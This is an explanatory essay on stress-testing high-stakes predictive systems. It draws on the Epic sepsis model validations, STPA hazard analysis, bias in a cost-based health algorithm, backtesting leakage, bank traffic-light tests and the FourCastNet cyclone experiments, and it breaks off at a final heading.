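# Stress-testing high-stakes predictive systems: finding unintended behaviour without stalling development

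## What predictive systems do and how a good score can hide a bad one

A predictive system is software that forecasts an event or a quantity, or recommends a decision based on such a forecast. Weather services use these systems to forecast storms, banks to estimate how much they could lose in a bad month, airlines to advise pilots whether to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and hospitals to warn staff that a patient may be about to get worse. Many of these systems score well on average, but the average includes many easy cases, and the serious errors tend to occur in the hard ones. Whoever relies on a system therefore needs a way to look for its failures deliberately, and some idea of when they have looked enough.

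A phone app that forecasts rain is a predictive system. Suppose it is right on nine days in ten but misses nearly every summer thunderstorm. This is an *unintended behaviour*, a pattern in a system's outputs that its makers did not want and that its ordinary accuracy score does not reveal. Anyone who suspects the problem can run the app on fifty past thunderstorm days and count the misses. That would be a *stress test*, a test under conditions chosen because the system is likely to fail in them or because failure there would do serious harm. The *baseline* is whatever people use now, such as the radio forecast, and the app must match or beat it. The *test set* is the days that the developers kept out of development, so that the app's score on them estimates how it will do on new days. Days that the developers used for tuning can't provide that estimate, because they adjusted the app using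 the known weather on those days.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection that damages the organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids help, but the early signs are vague, so sepsis is an obvious target for prediction. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model to predict it, and hundreds of hospitals began using the model.

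The Epic Sepsis Model is a penalised logistic regression. It converts a weighted sum of inputs into a risk score, and a penalty during fitting keeps the weights small. Its roughly 50 inputs include vital signs, laboratory results, earlier hospital visits and medication orders. Epic fitted the model to about 405,000 patient encounters from three health-care organisations. The software recalculates each patient's score, from 0 to 100, every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic recommends a threshold between 5 and 8.

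Epic's own documentation gave the model an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", but the quantity has a simple meaning:

AUROC = P(score of a random patient with sepsis > score of a random patient without it)

with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the figure at the University of Michigan's hospital. They studied 27,697 patients with 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%. The AUROC was 0.63. Pairing every hospitalisation with sepsis with every one without gives about 92 million pairs, and the patient with sepsis had the higher score in roughly 58 million of them. The university's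 announcement, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, mistakenly described this as sorting patients correctly 63% of the time. AUROC measures how the model ranks pairs of patients, and it can't be used to work out how many alerts a ward will get.

At an alert threshold of six, the one Michigan used, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). All but 183 of the 843 patients it caught received timely antibiotics anyway.

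### A thousand patients

Three further measures describe what happens at a threshold. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with sepsis who trigger an alert, here 33%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without sepsis who trigger none, which the Michigan counts put at 83%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that turn out to be right. To see how they fit together, apply the first two to 1,000 hospitalised patients, 7% of whom have sepsis:

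| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 23 | 47 | 70 |
| No sepsis | 158 | 772 | 930 |
| Total | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Even with a specificity of 83%, 158 of the 181 alerts are false, because 17% of the large group of patients without sepsis is far more people than 33% of the small group with it. The positive predictive value is 23 in 181, or about 13% (the published figure is 12%, because the true sepsis rate was slightly under 7%). A nurse who answers every first alert must assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. About five of the 23 correctly flagged patients received their antibiotics late.

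The absence of an alert is not very informative either. A patient with no alert still has a risk of 47 in 819, or 5.7%, compared with 7% for all patients. Accuracy, the share of patients the system classifies correctly, is 79.5% here, while a system that never raised an alert would reach 93%. Accuracy alone is therefore not acceptable evidence when the event is rare.

A system is well *calibrated* if about 10% of the patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk go on to have the event, and likewise for other levels of risk. Halving every risk would ruin the calibration but leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged. Wong, Otles and colleagues found that the Epic model was also poorly calibrated, so a doctor could not safely read its score as a percentage.

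In a statement that Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the study had used a low threshold, which suits a rapid-response team trying to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would suit ward doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would cut the false alarms, but it would also raise the number of missed cases, already two in three. It would leave the AUROC at 0.63, since that figure does not depend on any threshold. Epic argued more convincingly that the 183 patients might otherwise have gone unnoticed. That works out at 38 alerted hospitalisations for each such patient, and whether this is worthwhile depends on how long a bedside check takes and how much harm an hour's delay does.

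How good a model looks also depends on what it is compared with. Epic's director of nursing informatics told Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, that in Epic's own analysis the model found about 10% more patients with sepsis than an older symptom checklist, while alerting on 27% fewer patients. The Michigan team instead compared the model with what doctors were already doing. A system can easily beat the checklist and still add little on a ward with attentive staff.

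### Where the higher figure came from

Karandeep Singh, the Michigan study's senior researcher, traced the gap to two choices Epic made in development. Epic identified sepsis cases by billing codes, which vary between hospitals and departments, and set the onset of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and left out late scores. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it used a definition he thought had little clinical meaning. On this reading, both figures are correct but measure performance against different definitions of sepsis.

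Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, showed how much the timing matters by moving the cut-off time for 77,582 hospitalisations at the same hospital. They calculated the measures using the highest score each hospitalisation reached before a given moment, then did the same for an earlier moment. The model, the hospital and the threshold of six stayed the same.

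| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order for antibiotics, fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, at least one of those orders came before the patient met the formal criteria. A doctor already suspected sepsis by then, so an alert could add nothing new. Jenna Wiens, the corresponding author, said in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that some of the model's inputs probably encode the clinician's suspicion. Researchers use the term label leakage when information about the answer gets into the inputs. It is a textbook example of unintended behaviour because it improves the ordinary score.

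Leakage probably explains only part of the drop. Less data of any kind is available early in a stay, which makes prediction harder. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no access to doctors' orders. When they moved the cut-off to before the first order, its AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while Epic's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. A model that could not have used orders therefore still lost about 0.09, compared with Epic's 0.15. Whatever the cause, the Epic model was no better than chance in the period when a warning would have been most useful.

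Another unintended behaviour, a surge in sepsis alerts, added to nurses' workload in the spring of 2020. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alert volumes in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alerts that April. Nobody could have predicted this surge from a 2019 accuracy figure. Much of the rise may have been legitimate, since hospitals had cancelled routine surgery and the remaining patients were sicker, but the study did not measure whether the alerts were right.

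### The evidence since

The broadest check so far is *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), by a group at Northwell Health, a New York hospital network. It covers 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, with 2.3 million patients at 34 sites according to the abstract, or 40 according to the body of the paper. The group pooled three studies of the sepsis model and got an AUROC of 0.65. The 95% confidence interval, 0.61 to 0.70, lies wholly below Epic's range.

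All three studies behind the pooled number tested the first version of the model. Two are the Michigan studies above, whose dates overlap, so some hospitalisations count twice. The review used Kamran and colleagues' 0.62 rather than their 0.47. The third study covers nine hospitals, where the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Because results vary this much, the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital, as Patel and colleagues also say.

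Epic replied, in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that the studies mostly tested first-generation models, which is fair. Version 2, released in 2022, uses a different method based on a large set of small decision trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, in line with Epic's own 0.83 to 0.86. When they measured only up to the first sign that a clinician had recognised sepsis, the AUROC was still 0.80 to 0.90. The old version, running silently on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84, and was lower than the new one at every site.

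So the new model is a real improvement. It also shows how little even a good AUROC settles. At Michigan, with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, version 2 had a specificity of 83%, the same as its predecessor in 2021. Put that into the table of 1,000 patients and it catches 42 of the 70 cases where the old model caught 23, with the same 158 false alarms: four alerts in five are still wrong. In the actual Michigan cohort sepsis was rarer, at 4.1%, and the positive predictive value was 13%. (The two Michigan studies defined sepsis differently, so the comparison is rough.)

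The 4.1% figure leaves out patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour with no blood count available. The study excluded them on Epic's advice because Version 2 gives no reliable score in that hour without a count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the remaining cases means catching about 42% of all cases.

### Two ways for testing to go wrong

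Too little testing allows harm. The first version of Epic's model had been in use for about three years when the Michigan validation appeared, and Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. A hospital could have run the model for a few months with its alerts hidden from staff and counted how often it was right. By Epic's figures, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

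Too much testing, or the wrong kind, can keep a useful system out of use. In 2021 or earlier, MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients to standard care with or without staff seeing the Epic model's early sepsis warning. Epic's nursing director told Siwicki that patients with sepsis got antibiotics almost an hour sooner when staff saw the warnings, and that the hospital ended the trial early and turned the warnings on for everyone. Epic has an interest in reporting good results for its own product, and the result was partly due to the doctors and pharmacists who acted on the warnings. Kamran and colleagues cite other work that found no gain in time to antibiotics. Still, a committee that had seen only the model's AUROC of 0.63 would have had good reason to refuse the trial. Patients can also be harmed if testing never ends because each round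 of fixes requires another round of tests, while the old practice stays in place and continues to miss cases.

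## Deciding in advance what counts as a failure

Hundreds of hospitals had already installed Epic's model when the company and the Michigan researchers disagreed about what counts as a case of sepsis. A team that settles such questions before testing can't pick whichever definition gives the better result.

The team first states the intended use plainly: who sees the output, when they see it, what they can do about it, and what they would do without it. "Prompts a ward nurse to examine a patient before any doctor has ordered antibiotics" is a better statement than "predicts sepsis" because it specifies which alerts count as useful. The team then lists the losses it wants to avoid and works back to the outputs that could cause them. It ranks those outputs by how bad the loss would be and how likely somebody is to notice the error in time. How much effort this deserves depends on how much harm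 an error would do, a principle that bank supervisors also apply.

### Working back from losses

Engineers call this hazard analysis. One method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), suits predictive systems because it looks for accidents in which every part works as designed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe whose software was meant to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. Unfolding the legs produced a false signal. Engineers had expected this but left it out of the software's requirements, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres up. An accurate sepsis alert that reaches the nurse after the doctor has acted is the same sort of failure, though a much milder one.

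STPA has four steps, illustrated here with an invented system that forecasts river levels and recommends when to warn riverside towns of a flood.

1. **Losses and hazards.** A *loss* is damage to anything that the people concerned value, such as lives, property or public trust. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst circumstances, for instance "a town gets less than six hours' warning of a flood". Heavy rain isn't a hazard in this sense, because nobody can control it. A broken river gauge isn't one either, because it is only a possible cause. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten hazards, since reviewers struggle to see what is missing from a long list.
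2. **Control structure.** The team draws who acts on what, and what information comes back. The forecast goes to a duty officer, the officer sounds the sirens, and gauges and flood wardens report on the river.
3. **Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each action in the drawing and asks how it could do harm. It could be missing when needed, present when not needed, badly timed, or too short or too long. In the flood system, no warning goes out; or one goes out for a harmless rise; or it comes when the road is already under water; or the officer cancels it after the first peak although a second is on its way. Each entry must state the circumstances, because the same action is safe in others.
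4. **Loss scenarios.** The team works out why each unsafe action might happen. The officer might cancel too early because the screen shows only the next six hours.

Each hazard can be reversed to give a requirement. If the hazard is that a town gets less than six hours' warning, the requirement is that every town must get at least six. Another kind of requirement sets the response if the hazard occurs anyway, such as that the officer must call out the rescue service at once. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation for systems that learn by trial and error, makes writing requirements a separate step. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that analysts can word requirements so that they are testable, which turns a hazard list into a test plan.

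Missed alarms and false alarms need separate entries because they lead to different losses. *Systems-theoretic Hazard Analysis of Digital Human-System Interface Relevant to Reactor Trip* (2022) lists them separately for a nuclear plant, where a false alarm could lead an operator to shut down the reactor unnecessarily.

The method can start with little material. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied it to a model under development in the Netherlands that warns of sepsis in premature babies, working mainly from one published paper and a preliminary meeting with the developers. Their analysis of an automatic insulin system, by contrast, took monthly meetings over eight months. They also point out that people often disagree about which effects of an AI system count as harm, whereas everyone agrees that a crashed aircraft is a loss. The developers should therefore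 not write the list of losses alone.

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. They developed the method and refer readers to presentations at MIT-run workshops, so the claim warrants some caution. A more modest reason to use STPA here is that it makes a team write down what it fears in a form that other people can check.

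STPA is also a worst-case method, so it does not estimate how likely anything is. Leveson and Thomas allow a team to rank losses by importance, but not to dismiss an unsafe action because a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail too. Ranking hazards by the chance that someone will notice the error is therefore an addition to the method. It is useful for forecasts because an officer will question one that puts the river at 40 metres, but probably not one that is half a metre too low. The team can rank a hazard lower because of a safeguard, but should keep it on the list and test the belief that someone would notice.

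### Failures that an accuracy score misses

A system can be good at predicting the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra nursing and appointments. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. Although sicker people cost more on average, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, probably in part because they had poorer access to care.

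The researchers checked the algorithm's calibration for each group. Write *R* for the risk score and *Y* for the outcome. The score means the same thing for both groups if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

that is, if Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. With cost as *Y*, the two sides were close: $5,147 and $4,995 at the median score. With the number of chronic illnesses as *Y*, they were not. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Removing this gap would have raised the Black share of the patients selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

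Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models in the same way to predict different targets and looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target of the model | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

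A developer who judged these models by how well they found costly patients would choose the cost model, and making that model more accurate would not have solved the problem of bias. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the target to one that combined health with cost, they reduced the bias by 84% on one measure.

Doctors act on predictions, so a prediction can help to bring about the result it describes. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating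 the patients whom radiotherapy would have helped.

In an invented example of how the score changes, 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. When the hospital treats everyone, 60 of the slow group and 40 of the fast group survive. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow group still survive, but only 20 of the fast group do. Because the model gives only two different scores, its AUROC is the average of the share of survivors who were in the slow group and the share of deaths that were in the fast group.

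Before: (60/100 + 60/100) / 2 = 0.60

After: (60/80 + 80/120) / 2 = 0.71

Twenty more patients have died, yet the AUROC has gone up. Conversely, if doctors give an effective drug to the patients at highest risk, fewer of them fall ill, and the AUROC may drop because the system works. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect may help explain the low Michigan figure for the Epic model.

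Checking calibration gives a partial warning in the example, where the model predicted 40% survival for the fast group and the hospital now observes 20%. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after it goes into use has made no difference to outcomes, because either treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment had no effect. A loss of calibration can therefore accompany either better or worse outcomes. Their proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated everybody or nobody, and they used no patient data, so they show that the problem can occur but not how often it does. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend randomly choosing which caregivers get access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes.

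The damage can also last. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses a blood-oxygenating machine to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%. If the machine improves, nobody finds out that these patients could now live, because none of them receives it. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from.

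**Users who rely on the output too much, or ignore it.** A person who makes the final decision may not correct a system's errors, though developers often cite that person as a safeguard. In the programme Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors saw background information on the patients above a certain score and decided whom to consider. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while picking those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have given 26.9%. So the doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, and the study can't separate these from the doctors' trust in the score.

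Users can also trust a system too little and ignore its alerts. Leveson and Thomas treat a user's mistakes as having causes that a designer can look for. The information may be wrong, late or missing, or the user may misread or disregard correct information. Redesigning the screen won't help a nurse who has stopped reading the alerts because most of them are false. A team can test for excessive trust by planting wrong forecasts in an exercise and counting how many the users catch.

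### Writing the release criteria

Once it has ranked the hazards, the team writes a release criterion for each, a condition that the system must meet to go into use. The criterion should state the cases, the measure, the figure and what follows from failing. "Reliable in major floods" gives nobody anything to test. The consequence of failing belongs to one of three classes:

- **Blocks release.** The loss is severe, people are unlikely to notice in time, and no restriction would contain it.
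- **Limits the conditions of use.** The failure occurs only in a place, season or group that the team can identify, or an extra check would catch it. The system can go into use with that restriction.
- **Recorded and watched.** The loss is small, or slow enough for someone to step in. A named person keeps count, and the team fixes in advance the count at which the hazard moves up a class.

The team has to decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. Afterwards, people who have spent two years on a system that misses five floods will find reasons why five is acceptable, and opponents of the system can find reasons why it isn't. The two lower classes of failure also protect the project, because a team that can only block or ignore a failure will tend to block, and every block means another round of fixing.

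Criteria that compare the system with the baseline are easier to defend than absolute ones. Anyone who demands that a system catch 90% of floods must explain why 85% won't do, and how hard it is to reach 90% depends on which floods are in the test. If the old and new systems are tested on the same floods, both get the same easy and difficult cases. The comparison also matches the decision being made, which is between the new system and the old one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues define a model as harmful to a group of patients if the group's expected outcome is worse than under the earlier policy. Checking each group separately is useful because the average can improve while one group does worse.

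Sometimes the baseline is unacceptable. Predicting cost was normal practice across the industry that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms by how well they predicted it. A new product that matched those algorithms would have passed the comparison despite having the same bias. In a town with no warnings, almost any system would beat the baseline, including one too unreliable to trust with an evacuation. In such cases the system must both beat the baseline and meet a minimum standard that the team derives from the losses. For example, the standard might require that patients with equal scores be about equally ill, whatever their race.

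### The flood-warning system worked through

This example and its figures are invented. The baseline is a duty officer who reads the river gauges and sounds the sirens when the water passes a fixed mark. The test set has 40 past floods on the main river and 12 in a steep side valley, where the water rises faster.

| Hazard | Worst loss | Would anyone notice in time? | Class | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
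| 1. A main-river town gets less than six hours' warning, or none | Deaths | Rarely at night | Blocks release | No more cases than the baseline in the 40 floods, and none in the ten largest |
| 2. The officer sees an old forecast that looks current | Deaths | No | Blocks release | The screen shows a fault within 15 minutes in all 50 simulated gauge failures |
| 3. The officer stops reading the gauges when the forecast is calm | Deaths | Rarely | Limits use | Officers catch as many planted misses as they do without the system; otherwise a second officer reads the gauges every hour |
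| 4. A side-valley village gets less than two hours' warning | Deaths | Sometimes, through wardens upstream | Limits use | No more cases than the baseline in the 12 floods; otherwise the valley keeps the old procedure |
| 5. Needless warnings become so common that residents ignore them | Lost income, then deaths | Yes, within a season or two | Limits use | No more needless warnings than the baseline; otherwise the officer must confirm each one by telephone with a warden |
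| 6. Staff open a reservoir gate after a warning, no flood follows, and the record shows a false alarm | A later version warns too little | Only when someone refits the model | Recorded and watched | Staff log every gate opening, and the team reviews the log before each refit |

Hazards 3 and 4 could kill people, but neither blocks release, because the team has a restriction that would contain them. If the authority couldn't afford a second officer, hazard 3 would have to move up. Hazard 2 has an absolute criterion because the baseline has no forecast that could go out of date.

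Suppose the new system gives too little warning in four of the 40 main-river floods, none of them among the ten largest, while the baseline does so in seven. In the side valley, the new system gives too little warning in five of 12 floods and the baseline in three. If the new system also passes on hazard 2, it goes into use on the main river and the valley keeps the old procedure. The towns on the main river don't have to wait while the developers improve the system for the valley.

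### Surprises

One objection to listing failures in advance is that the list can contain only what its makers thought of. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in Washington state whose anti-theft device disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled them, and the ferries stood idle until tow trucks had removed them. The company probably would not have thought to include ferry crossings in a list of possible failures.

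The objection is right, but it has less force against a list of hazards than against a list of causes. Someone at Michigan could have listed "alerts exceed what the nurses can answer" without foreseeing a pandemic, and that entry would have covered the surge of 2020 whatever caused it. The method also helps somewhat in finding gaps. An unsafe action that leads to none of the listed hazards suggests that a hazard is missing, and *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a fixed structure for scenarios so that reviewers can see which ones nobody has considered. Leveson and Thomas claim that their four kinds of unsafe action are provably complete, but that claim doesn't cover the endless circumstances in which such an action might occur.

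So the team should reserve part of its effort for testing without a list. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab note that testing can reveal missing requirements, as well as behaviour that emerges only when the parts of a system interact. The share is a matter of judgement, but a fifth of the testing days seems a sensible start, with more for a system unlike anything the team has built before. This testing should be done by people who did not write the list. They can ask duty officers how they would fool the system, read its largest errors one by one, or have a program search for inputs that make it fail.

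The team ranks each finding in the same way, by how severe it is and how likely someone is to notice it, so a surprise doesn't block release merely because it is new. The team may add criteria at this stage if it records the date and the reason, but it may not relax existing ones.

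## Replaying past events and withholding the extreme ones

The flood-warning team in the example compared its new system with a duty officer on 52 floods that had already happened. Forecasters call this *backtesting*. It takes days where a live trial would take years, because big floods are rare, and it goes like this:

1. Freeze the system. Nobody changes the code, the settings or the alert threshold until the run is over.
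2. Pick a past date and give the system only what it would have had at that hour: the gauge readings as they arrived, gaps and errors included, and that morning's rain forecast instead of the rain that later fell.
3. Save the forecast, move to the next date and repeat. Include quiet days, or there will be no false alarms to count.
4. Compare the saved forecasts with what happened, and with what the baseline would have done on the same dates.

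Step 2 is difficult because archives can include corrections that were missing from the live data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions Enron, the American energy company, which later restated its earnings for 1998 to 2001. Many financial databases hold only the restated figures, so a model that predicts Enron's collapse from them has been given part of the answer.

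### How the answer leaks in

Language models make the problem worse because they are trained on much of the internet, and nobody can list exactly what they have learned from it. Developers test the models' forecasting by asking about past events, such as whether a candidate won an election, and scoring the probabilities they give. Paleka and colleagues found several ways that information from after the forecast date gets into these tests.

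The choice of questions can reveal the answer. In 2021 someone could reasonably have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A test run in 2025 can include that question only if its answer is already known, and that answer could only be "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026. A model can deduce this without forecasting if it has information that it is being tested in 2025. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had this kind of flaw, and in another at least 10%. Testers can avoid the flaw by keeping only questions for which they could have confirmed every possible answer by the test date.

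Some developers write their questions after the events, from news reports. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the questions can include details nobody would have asked about beforehand. One such question asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in that set were too specific in this way, though they admit the judgement is subjective. Even weak classifiers answered more than 80% of the set's yes-or-no questions correctly.

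Search engines also leak information about later events. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 returned pages about American politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the riot of 2021, because the search engine's ranking reflected what happened later. Filtering out pages that reveal the answer helps, but it can also remove pages whose original version would have misled the forecaster, which makes the system look better than it is.

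A model's stated training cutoff doesn't guarantee that its training data excludes later events either. OpenAI gave a cutoff of October 2023 for a version of GPT-4o, and the model answered that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its knowledge ended in November, it gave the correct date for the meeting. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October were already discussing a visit. Still, the safe choice is to test only on events after the model's release.

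Whoever reviews a backtest should therefore ask when each input became available, which may be much later than the date it describes.

### The traffic-light test for banks

Bank regulators have formal rules for backtesting. Each day, a bank's model estimates a loss that the bank should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. The Central Bank of Bahrain's *CA-9.6 Backtesting* defines a day with a larger loss as an *exception* and counts the exceptions over the previous 250 business days. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorts the count into a green zone (up to four exceptions), a yellow zone (five to nine) and a red zone (ten or more).

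If the chance of an exception is *p* each day and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the probabilities for each zone gives this table:

| Chance of an exception per day | Expected exceptions | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
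| 1% (a sound model) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.025% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A sound model falls in the yellow zone about one year in nine. A model that produces exceptions at twice the rate it should stays green in 44% of years, so a green result is weak evidence that a model is good. A red result is strong evidence that a model is bad, because a sound model would get one about once in 4,000 years. The yellow zone exists because both sound and unsound models often fall in it. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, a rule of the Saudi central bank, encourages a bank in that zone to supply more information about its model before the regulator acts.

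Under the table published by SIF, the Swiss government's office for international finance, a bank's fifth exception raises the multiplier on its capital requirement from 1.50 to 1.70, and the tenth raises it to 2.00. A bank with a sound model therefore has about an 11% chance each year of having to hold at least 13% more capital through bad luck alone.

In August 2026, the Basel market-risk standard on the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) website still included the rule in its backtesting chapter, which now calls the yellow zone amber. The version reproduced in Better Regulation's *MAR32 Internal models approach* (2020), effective from January 2023, requires a bank that wants to use its own models to pass backtests both for the whole bank and for each trading desk concerned. Basel standards bind a bank only once its country adopts them, so the rule in force can differ between countries.

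The traffic-light test has two weaknesses that also matter outside banking. It counts exceptions but ignores their size, so a loss just over the forecast counts the same as one that ruins the bank. Bad days also tend to cluster in a crisis, so the number of exceptions varies more from year to year than the table suggests. A model can stay in the green zone through several calm years without being tested in the kind of market that regulators worry about.

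### Training without the strongest storms

To test how its system will handle something worse than anything in its training data, a team can remove the most extreme cases from that data, retrain the system, and test it on extreme cases. For comparison, it also trains a copy with the same number of ordinary cases removed. If only the system trained without the extreme cases fails, the smaller amount of data can't be the reason.

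Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, withheld strong cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. FourCastNet learns from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They took the data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals anywhere in the tropics. This removed a quarter of the samples, including roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones, because stronger cyclones have lower pressure. They then tested the model on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023.

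One of these was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day in 2023. The model trained on all the data and the model trained with random samples removed both forecast the strengthening fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all their forecasts took the pressure below 970 hectopascals, which is Category 5. The model trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken and then slowly recover. Its forecast pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days, which would be a moderate Category 3 storm, and its output showed no sign of a problem. The pattern was the same for the other storms.

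The usual scores would not have revealed this, because all three models forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and storm paths about equally well.

The researchers also removed the strong cyclones from the training data for one ocean basin at a time, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. This time the model forecast strengthening for every Category 5 storm they tested in that basin, and for many of them it forecast pressures well below 970 hectopascals. On three of the 13 western Pacific storms, it did about as well as the model trained on all the data. It had evidently applied what it learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another.

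Even without the strong tropical cyclones, the training data included plenty of storms from higher latitudes with pressures just as low, but these were not enough for the model to learn to forecast the missing cyclones. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. So a tester should check whether the training data include the same mechanism at the same strength anywhere. For the flood system's steep side valley, flash floods in other steep valleys would probably be more useful training data than bigger floods on the main river.

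Sun and colleagues tested one model on one type of weather. They expect their finding to hold for other AI weather models because those models learn in a similar way, but they did not test any. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) offers a partial counterexample. It describes StormGen, a system that generates realistic rainstorms. Its developers withheld the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and StormGen still produced storms beyond the range of its training data. However, they gave it the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and specified that the storm should be extreme, whereas a forecasting model has to predict that a storm will become extreme.

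Withholding extremes also requires retraining the system, which is expensive, and a hospital or weather service that buys a closed product can't retrain it.

### Do AI weather models fail on records?

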